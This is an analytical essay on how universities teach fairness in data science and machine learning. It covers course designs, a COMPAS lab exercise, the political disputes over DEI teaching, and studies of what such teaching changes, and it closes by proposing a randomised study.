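Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019), in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, describe a semester-long course they developed at New York University. It first ran in spring 2019, for graduate students and advanced undergraduates. They had noticed that existing ethics courses relied entirely on texts, and that technical students often regarded these courses as "a distraction from the 'real' material". Students in their course write code every week.

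| Module | Weeks | Main topics | Lab work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | Cases of online price and advertising discrimination, and a preview of the impossibility results | Reproducing part of ProPublica's COMPAS analysis |
| The data science lifecycle | 2 | Checking and cleaning data, and how unrepresentative data affect a classifier | Profiling a dataset and filling in missing values |
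| Fairness and diversity | 3 | Group, individual and causal definitions, and their legal and philosophical background | More work on ProPublica's data, with AI Fairness 360 |
| Transparency | 2 | Auditing a model from outside and explaining its decisions | Explaining single predictions, and labelling rankings |
| Privacy | 2 | The limits of anonymous data, and adding random noise to protect individuals | Generating synthetic data |
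| Law and professional ethics | 2 | Data protection law and codes of ethics | |

Stoyanovich and Lewis teach the impossibility results in the first week to dispel any belief that technology alone can solve the problem. They also chose not to require a machine learning course beforehand, so students can study the subject early in their degree and the course is open to people from law and social science as well as computer science.

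Students complete four homework assignments, each taking about two weeks, in which they write programs and short essays interpreting the results. They then work in pairs on a project for about four weeks. Each pair picks an automated decision system, usually an entry in a public data science competition, and writes a "nutritional label" that explains how it works. The pair has to compare the system's accuracy across groups, choose a fairness measure and justify the choice. In the last part of the report, they also say whether they would be comfortable seeing the system in use.

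One student from the first year wrote that choosing the mean or the median to set an insurance rate is an ethical decision, and that many people hide behind statistics to avoid taking an ethical stance. Suppose nine drivers each cost an insurer $100 a year and a tenth costs $9,100. The mean is $1,000 and the median is $100. If the insurer charges everyone the mean, the nine subsidize the tenth. If it charges everyone the median, it will go bankrupt unless it finds the rest of the money elsewhere. A programmer who treats the two as interchangeable will not notice that choosing between them affects who pays.

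A full course needs a teacher who knows both the technical and the legal material, and Stoyanovich and Lewis say that such people are scarce. An optional course also tends to attract students who already care about fairness. Stoyanovich and Lewis were therefore planning an undergraduate version that New York University's new data science major would require, along with modules for other courses, so one university can follow both models.

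### One lesson, with ProPublica's data

Several of the New York labs use the COMPAS data. In a lesson built on them, students could load the records of defendants in Broward County, which contain each person's race, score from 1 to 10 and whether the person was arrested again within two years. They would first reproduce ProPublica's error rates. To do so, they would have to pick the score at which a defendant counts as higher-risk, and they could see how much the racial gap depends on that choice.

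Next they calculate the ratio of selection rates in AI Fairness 360, where the user must declare which outcome is favourable. In these records, a 1 means that the person reoffended or that the tool predicted it. A student who carelessly enters 1 as the favourable outcome tells the software that a higher-risk rating is good. With ProPublica's cut-off of 5, the tool rated 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of White defendants higher-risk, so the student gets a ratio of 1.69 and may report that Black defendants do well. A student who enters 0 uses the same function on the same ratings, but compares the shares rated lower-risk, 41.2% and 65.2%, and gets a ratio of 0.63.

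The class then has to decide whether its report should lead with false positive rates, as ProPublica's did, or with precision, as Northpointe's reply did.

Students can train a classifier of their own and try to repair the data. Reweighing would count each Black defendant who did not reoffend 1.10 times and each White defendant who did 1.18 times, and would give everyone else a weight of about 0.9. Whether this corrects the records or distorts them depends on how much of the gap in recorded reoffending comes from unequal policing. Students can't determine this from the data, so they have to argue for an assumption and say what evidence would change their minds.

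Supporters of embedded ethics could use the first part of this lesson in a single class on error rates. Someone who thinks universities should teach less of the subject might keep the calculations and drop the argument about policing. Teachers who put justice first would want that argument earlier in the lesson.

### Teaching centred on justice and history

Justice-centred teaching starts with questions such as why a court wanted a risk score and what else it might have done to help people stay out of trouble. A student could get every calculation in the COMPAS lesson right without asking them. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) define justice as giving people what they need in view of the particular barriers that stop them from participating fully in society, and helping to remove those barriers. They add that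 this requires finding out what a community needs, since outsiders may guess wrong.

In the loan example, a class taught this way might begin by interviewing people in group B. Some might prefer smaller loans, or repayment dates that fit irregular pay, to a different approval threshold. No criterion for a fair classifier would reveal this, because the criteria apply only to decisions about the loan already on offer.

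Andrews and colleagues spent ten weeks writing a guide for scoring course syllabi on 20 criteria, each marked from 0 to 3. Some criteria cover inclusive teaching, such as the range of authors students read and the kinds of assessment they face. Others cover fairness itself, including whether the course puts metrics in context, names the harms and deals with historical inequalities. An instructor who taught only the formulas would score badly on these. The team had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, apply the guide to 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. It assessed each syllabus from four points of view, including those of an instructor and a department chair, because people in different roles look for different things.

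Even people who don't share the politics of this kind of teaching have a good practical reason to support it. Historical knowledge helps data scientists decide which features to examine, which they can't learn from a formula. For example, someone who knows the history of redlining has a reason to check a postcode feature closely, even when the scores are calibrated.

The scoring guide is weaker evidence. The instructions for the simulated department chair include looking for inclusive teaching and "decolonized approaches", so a high score shows that a syllabus fits the team's view of a good course, not that students learn more. A syllabus is also an imperfect guide to what is taught, since an instructor may spend an hour on a topic that it covers in three words. Andrews and colleagues found some of their syllabi through a conference on access and equity, so the sample may lean towards courses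 they would like.

### The case for teaching less

According to Dougherty, people who want less ethics in technical courses mostly make their case in conversation with colleagues. Dougherty sets out their objections to answer them.

The most concrete objection is that courses are already full. Dougherty accepts that theory courses are dense and that many have already dropped topics that earlier generations taught. The reply is that machine learning and software engineering courses are under similar pressure and have still made room, usually with a single class session or less. That shows it is possible, but the material still takes time from other topics. Spending ten to fifteen minutes on each of eight major theorems would take 80 to 120 minutes, or one to two lectures. A sceptic can reasonably ask what else students would have learned in that time. The written commentary on reductions is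 easier to defend, since it adds only a paragraph to existing homework.

Instructors also object that they have no training in ethics. Dougherty answers that they need only supply the theorem and a good question, and that students benefit from watching a teacher ask something without claiming to know the answer. This works well for open questions, but less well when the answer depends on facts the instructor doesn't know. If a class decides that our lender should use separate thresholds for A and B, and nobody in the room has heard of disparate treatment, the students will leave with a proposal that could get an employer sued. Harvard's model partly avoids this problem by pairing the instructor with a specialist, although a philosopher may not know the law either, and few universities have enough specialists.

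A deeper objection is that technical results are value-neutral. Chouldechova's identity is arithmetic and would hold for two groups of light bulbs. On this view, a mathematics lecturer has no reason to add moral commentary to it. Dougherty replies that theorists present the impossibility results as findings about what fair systems can achieve, and that leaving such results out of a course gives students a particular picture of the field. The proof contains no values, and an instructor can teach it without any. But someone still has to choose which theorems and examples to teach, and leaving out applications to people is one of those choices.

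The political objection has come mostly from outside universities. Defending Education, an American advocacy group, opposes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in education. In August 2026 it published a report warning, according to The Center Square, that DEI principles would still reach students through AI even though universities had publicly backed away from them. According to *美大學AI教育工具引爭議*, a summary on a Taiwanese news site (葉, 2026), the report criticises universities for defining bias in terms of race, gender, language and identity and then treating equity as the necessary correction. One of its targets is a set of school lessons from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has reached 1.5 million students. In one exercise, students train an AI system on a biased dataset and see how the results go wrong.

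Casey Ryan, an investigative reporter for the group, has made the case in two opinion articles. In *DEI's New Frontier*, Ryan (2026) attacks a sample policy from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, that would have schools regularly audit AI tools to find and reduce bias. Ryan thinks this would replace the most accurate answer with the most politically correct one. In *The Hidden AI Battle For America's Classrooms*, Ryan associates the phrase "algorithmic bias" with the claim that white and Asian men write most AI programs and build in their own prejudices.

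Ryan's worry about accuracy is justified for some remedies but not others. Equalizing approval rates would raise our lender's mistakes from 400 to 580. But the face-analysis companies reduced bias by making fewer errors, and the makers of the health algorithm reduced it by choosing a better label. Neither case depended on who wrote the program. The lesson of the biased-dataset exercise also holds whatever one thinks of DEI, because a classifier trained on unrepresentative data will make mistakes whether the groups are races or dog breeds.

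The objection is stronger when an instructor defines bias as any difference in selection rates, because students will then conclude that our lender is biased before they have heard the argument for a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who make that argument, are not political campaigners. Defending Education mainly criticises school curricula and university research centres, but its complaint would apply equally to a university data science course that taught one side of an unresolved dispute as a definition.

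Dougherty regards this as the most serious objection and answers it by distinguishing political teaching from politicised teaching. A question is political in the broad sense if it concerns how people organise their life together, and whether a court should use risk scores clearly does. Teaching becomes politicised when the instructor takes sides in a partisan dispute or expects students to adopt a particular conclusion. Dougherty agrees that this happens and that it damages trust. Dougherty's remedy is to ask questions, analyse real systems and mark students on how well they reason.

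The distinction is useful, but instructors can also tilt a discussion through their choice of questions. A class that hears only "Who does this system harm?" may never consider the harm to a good applicant in group A whose loan goes to someone four times less likely to repay. A fairer test of a lesson is whether supporters of each criterion would recognise their best argument in it. Dougherty's answer is also a better defence of short modules, which can leave their question open, than of justice-centred courses, which start from a view of what justice requires. Defenders of such a course would have to argue that its view is correct, or at least that students should study it closely, rather than that the course is neutral.

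### Curriculum guidelines and political pressure

Professional bodies have sided with people who want more ethics teaching. In 2018 the US National Academies recommended that universities weave ethics into data science degrees from the beginning and throughout. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, the guidelines of the main American computing societies, makes "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" its own knowledge area, to be spread across the degree. Both are closer to embedded ethics than to a separate course, although a university could follow them and also offer a full course. Dougherty complains that the 2023 guidelines give teachers of theory no specific help.

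American governments have been pushing universities to drop DEI requirements. The U.S. Department of Education counts more than 300 colleges and universities that have ended such requirements, closed DEI offices or changed related policies. Because the count combines these changes, it doesn't show how many institutions altered what they teach. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the University of North Carolina system told its 16 universities to stop requiring course credits related to DEI, but issued waivers that let some majors keep requiring courses with titles such as "Feminist Theory".

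These measures were not written for data science, and their effect on fairness teaching depends partly on the course model. Under a rule like North Carolina's, an optional course in responsible data science could continue. A compulsory one could continue only if officials agreed that it was not about DEI or granted a waiver. The rule would be hardest to apply to a 15-minute module in a machine learning course, because the module carries no credits of its own. Political pressure may therefore push universities towards embedded ethics regardless of how well it works.

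Instructors may also avoid the subject even when no rule forbids it. In *After Kentucky Banned DEI*, Quinn (2026) reports that a state senator, Gary Boswell, complained to the attorney general's office about a course his granddaughter had to take at a public institution. Boswell said the professor had told the class that the course had been renamed to get round the state's DEI ban. According to the article's headline, a senator wanted the professor "fired or worse". The course had no known connection with data science, but a lecturer planning a compulsory session on racial bias in lending might well reconsider after reading about the case.

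Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported on 3 December that the administration had withdrawn more than 100 federal Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias. That document dealt with schools' use of AI in teaching, so its withdrawal doesn't stop universities from teaching about fairness, but it removes one official reason for future teachers and software suppliers to study the subject.

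### Competence, and who decides

Much of this dispute is about whether fairness is part of technical competence. The health algorithm missed many of the patients hospitals wanted to find, though its developers could say they had done their job because it predicted costs well. Calling this a technical failure doesn't require a theory of justice. The same is true when an analyst deletes race from the data and believes its influence is gone, or reports overall accuracy without checking it for each group. Even Ryan, who wants AI to give the most accurate answer, has reason to want students to learn about these failures.

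A well-trained data scientist will know which fairness criteria conflict, but that knowledge doesn't determine which one to give up. Someone who wants to keep politics out of the classroom could teach everything up to that choice and then stop. Supporters of justice-centred teaching would object that this leaves the choice to students' future employers, who have interests of their own.

The other disagreement is over who decides which view of fairness students learn. Dougherty would leave the conclusion to each student and judge only the reasoning. Andrews and colleagues offer departments a standard for measuring their courses. Ryan wants state and federal officials to step in because taxpayers fund the universities. According to 葉's summary, the Defending Education report concludes that whoever has the power to define "responsible" and "ethical" AI will determine what those words mean in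 education. Andrews and colleagues similarly write that evaluations of syllabi are never neutral, but they would give that power to very different people. Teaching several views would make the choice less one-sided, but with only 12 weeks or 15 minutes available, someone still has to decide which views to include.

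## What teaching changes: the evidence

Many computing students get neither the 12 weeks nor the 15 minutes of teaching. People who discuss how many students are taught ethics often quote three figures together: 12%, 33% and 55%. The 12% comes from Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, who looked for ethics in course syllabi for *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (2019). Fiesler, a co-author, gives the result as 12% of technical classes. Weichert, Kim and colleagues read the degree requirements of 250 universities for *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (2025). Barkhuff and Zegura drew a random sample of American degrees for *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026).

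| Source | What counts as a yes | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltz and colleagues | A technical machine learning course mentions ethics | Syllabi from computing programmes | 12% |
| Weichert and colleagues | A computer science degree requires a separate course on computing ethics | 250 highly ranked or research-intensive universities in 33 countries | 33% |
| Barkhuff and Zegura | A computer science degree requires ethics in any form | 100 American degrees chosen at random | 55% |

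The rising figures do not show that ethics teaching has grown, because the first counts courses and the other two count degrees. A degree can require ethics even if only one of its 20 courses mentions it. Weichert and colleagues also left out ethics taught inside technical courses, so a university that relied on modules like Harvard's would count as having no ethics requirement.

The samples also differ. Among the 145 American universities that Weichert and colleagues examined, 40% required a separate course. The remaining gap between 40% and 55% could come from embedded modules, the smaller colleges in the random sample, or partly from chance, since a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

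All three figures are also poor guides to how many students learn about fair classifiers. A course on privacy law or professional conduct would satisfy most ethics requirements, and a student could pass it without calculating a false positive rate. Weichert and colleagues looked only at computer science degrees, even at universities that also offered data science degrees.

### A randomised experiment with 400 engineers

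The best evidence on what makes a classifier less biased comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), which measured the models people built. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict adults' maths scores from biographical details like those on a job application. Most were students in a machine learning bootcamp who did the task as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer predicted scores for 20,000 people, making 8.2 million predictions in total. Those people had taken an international maths test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score, and could also change only a person's gender to see whether the prediction changed.

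The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

1. The first group got representative training data.
2. The second got biased training data and no help.
3. The third got the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth got the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct an unrepresentative sample.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" in their registered plan for the experiment. The people in the dataset fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which put women at a disadvantage.

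Representative data mattered most. Engineers who had it made less biased predictions, and a third of the benefit came from their working harder. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data.

This result supports LeCun's side of the argument about whether bias comes from the data or the algorithm. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. Only about 20 of the engineers (5%) were Black or Latino, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference there. Mixed-gender teams could still help, because two men's errors tended to coincide, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of the error than averaging two men's.

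But the experiment could not test Stinson's main complaint, about design choices, because the researchers had already chosen what to predict and how to measure success. The labels were real test scores, so the engineers also never had to notice a bad label, the main fault in the health algorithm.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, not bias. For example, suppose a woman's true score is 270. Four engineers with biased data predict 240, 250, 260 and 270, and four others, who got the reminder, predict 250, 255, 255 and 260. The second group is more accurate, with an average squared error of about 238 rather than 350. But both groups' predictions are 15 points too low on average, so an employer who used either group's models would continue to underrate her.

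Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers given only the reminder.

The researchers randomised who received the paper but not who understood it, and the engineers who understood it may have been better at the job to begin with. The result therefore doesn't show that technical teaching works once students understand it. Reading a short paper is also very different from taking a course. The methods the paper drew on included SMOTE, which Lamba and colleagues left out of their own comparison.

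The four-page published summary describes these effects without giving their sizes. Cowgill's CV lists the full study as a working paper. The sample was also smaller than the 200 freelancers specified in the registered plan.

The experiment rewarded fairness more than many jobs do. The researchers judged each program on a representative population, so an engineer who removed the bias got a better grade. But companies often test a model on records with the same faults as the training data. In the earlier example of managers who overlooked able people in group B, repairing the data made the model look less accurate against the managers' ratings. An engineer paid for measured accuracy would lose money by making that repair.

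### Students' confidence before and after a module

Most studies of teaching rely on what students say about themselves. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto surveyed computing students before and after an ethics module, asking about their interest in the subject and their confidence in handling ethical problems. *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a summary of their 2022 study, gives the average scores for 217 students who had the module and 624 who did not.

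| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| No module | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The two groups started with almost equal scores, and the module group gained 3.9 points more than the other group. That difference is nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is large for so little teaching.

Horton and colleagues then studied students who had modules in several courses. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first module helped again, but having several in one semester did not raise students' confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and a later module restored them. The study's abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, concludes that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence.

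These surveys measure attitudes, and a student can feel more able to deal with bias without being more able to. Someone who finishes a module believing that deleting race from the data solves the problem might still report high confidence. Whether a few modules are enough depends on their purpose. They may be enough to keep students interested, but the surveys can't show whether students would notice that a label is wrong.

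Surveys of longer courses have the same weakness. Yacoby (2026), in *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*, describes an elective at Wellesley College that pairs each technical method with a real case that challenges its value. Twelve of the 16 students answered a survey. All 12 said the mathematics helped them understand the ethics, and nine said the ethics helped them understand the mathematics. This fits the argument for teaching the two together, but Yacoby points out that the survey had no control group, and students who choose such a course probably like the idea already. *Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026) surveyed students in a first-year computing course that is closer to the justice-centred model. More of them came to see diversity and ethics as important, and they reported a much better understanding of how both relate to technical work.

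Some students have produced work that could have been tested. In spring 2017, five groups in a machine learning class at Santa Clara University tried a fairness tool on data about loans and criminal justice, then presented their results to more than 80 classmates. Raicu reports in *On Ethics and Machine Learning* that the groups found bias in the data and that correcting it sometimes made the models more accurate. Only one presentation used the word "ethics". Raicu saw the whole class pay close attention, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the listeners could later do the same with their own data.

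### Learning about labels by making them

In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) had students in the Netherlands and Denmark create labels themselves. Working in groups, the students rated the amount of hair in each of 100 or 200 photographs of skin lesions as none, some or a lot, then compared their ratings. Hair can mislead a program that classifies lesions, and people can reasonably disagree about how much is "a lot".

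Afterwards, 43 students completed a survey. The share who reported a good or full understanding of bias in machine learning rose from 45% before the exercise to 79% after it, and 69% thought the exercise had taught them more about bias than a lecture would. But the students gave both ratings at the end, when they may have underestimated what they had known at the start. There was also no control group, so a good lecture might have produced the same rise.

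The exercise also produced something closer to a test of knowledge. Raumanns and colleagues calculated how well each group's ratings agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.62, which they call moderate, yet 69% of students said their group's ratings were consistent. Raumanns and colleagues call this a "consensus illusion". That seems too strong, because 0.62 is substantial agreement on another widely used scale, and about a fifth of the students did report inconsistency.

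Students most often suggested making the ratings more consistent, with clearer guidelines or example pictures. Raumanns and colleagues take this as a sign that many had not understood that disagreement can carry information. But it is sensible to ask for clearer guidelines when rating hair in a photograph. The more important lesson for fairness is that consistent labels can still be unfair, as they were at St George's. Rating job applications might teach students this better than rating hair.

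### Where students apply for jobs

Abdalla, Stinson and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey then compared each person's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. When the two seemed to conflict, it showed the respondent examples of what the company had done. Only 55% of these respondents said the information made them less likely to apply. Others said that they needed the money, that someone else would take the job, or that every large company does such things. One wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

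The study can't show that ethics teaching fails, because nearly all the respondents had been taught ethics in some form and there was no comparison group of students who had not. Untaught students might have cared even less. The survey also covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not discrimination. A graduate who joins a large company for the salary may still build a careful classifier there.

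The study does show that some graduates feel they have little freedom to act on ethical concerns. Abdalla and colleagues cite earlier interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder, which found that students were hard to interest in ethics because they thought employers did not value it. Respondents may also have felt more alone in their concerns than they were. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, only 1% thought that most people in their field felt that way. A teacher could correct that impression in a few minutes by polling the class.

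### What the results imply for each kind of teaching

Short modules have the best evidence of any teaching model, but only for attitudes. Confidence faded between semesters, which is a good argument for spreading modules across a degree, as Smith College does. Extra modules in one semester added nothing, which argues against packing them into a single year. The evidence is less favourable for practical skill. The technical paper given to engineers was about as short as a module, and most of them didn't follow it.

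A full technical course would give students time to practise such methods until they understood them. The engineers who understood the paper did reduce bias, which is a reason to expect a course to help, but this evidence is only indirect because those engineers selected themselves.

The experiment gives some support to justice-centred teaching because it showed that the data were important, and someone who knows how a society has treated a group has a better chance of guessing who is missing from its records. But the engineers' task was fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test what supporters of this teaching value most, such as asking the people affected what they need or deciding not to build a system at all.

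People who want to teach less can also fairly point to the experiment. If better data reduces bias more than advice does, a company might do better to spend on data than on training. But someone at the company has to realise the data are bad before anyone will pay to replace them. These studies also don't test the sceptics' main worry, that students who spend time on ethics learn less of the technical material.

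### A study that could decide between them

Weichert and colleagues call for research comparing embedded and standalone teaching, including the effects on graduates' careers. Settling the dispute over content as well would require a study that randomly assigns students to different kinds of teaching and then tests the models they build.

Universities could assign whole classes of the same machine learning course to one of four versions. The first would cover only technical material, with no fairness content. The second would add three short modules on fairness. The third would spend five weeks on fairness metrics, data repair and the law, with weekly programming. The fourth would spend five weeks on the history of the data and the people the system affects. Because the last two versions take equal time, a difference between their students would have to come from what they were taught or how.

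Six months later, the researchers would pay the students to complete four tasks. The instructions would not mention fairness, because mentioning it would act as a reminder like the one in the experiment.

1. **A bad label.** A hospital wants to find its sickest patients and supplies their costs as the label, but its files also contain their illnesses. A good answer changes the label.
2. **Missing people.** A lender's files have lost four out of five borrowers in group B who repaid, and a note in the documentation explains how. A good answer gives the remaining ones more weight.
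3. **Nothing to repair.** The records are those of our lender, with accurate labels and unequal base rates. A good answer leaves the data alone, reports the gaps and explains which criteria conflict.
4. **The wrong product.** A lender asks for a better approval model, but its complaint files show that most borrowers in group B want repayment dates that fit irregular pay. A good answer tells the lender so.

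The researchers would create the data, so they would know the true outcomes. Supporters of every criterion should be able to accept the first two tasks, because the repair makes the model predict those outcomes more accurately. The third task would identify students who have learned to treat every gap as an error. The fourth could show a benefit of justice-centred teaching that error rates can't measure. Graders with opposing views would mark the written answers without knowing which course each student had taken.

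The researchers should also test whether students still apply what they were taught under the kind of pressure they would face at work. They could tell a random half of the students that their pay depends on accuracy in the client's own records, and the other half that it depends on accuracy among everyone the model will be used on. All the students should be free to use AI tools, as they would be in a job. They should also all take the same technical exam at the end of the course, which would show how much less technical material they learned because of the time spent on fairness.

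Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose 30% of students with no fairness teaching would notice the bad label, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. They would need about 160 students per version if they could assign each student separately. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so assigning whole classes of 30 would raise that to about 400, assuming the resemblance is modest. Four versions would then need about 1,600 students in more than 50 classes, so several universities would have to work together.

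If students who had three modules did as well on the first three tasks as those who had five weeks, universities could keep the modules and save the time. If only the five-week students repaired the data correctly, the modules would seem to raise students' confidence without improving their skill. If students with no fairness teaching built equally good models and did better on the technical exam, that would support teaching less about fairness, a position that now lacks such evidence.
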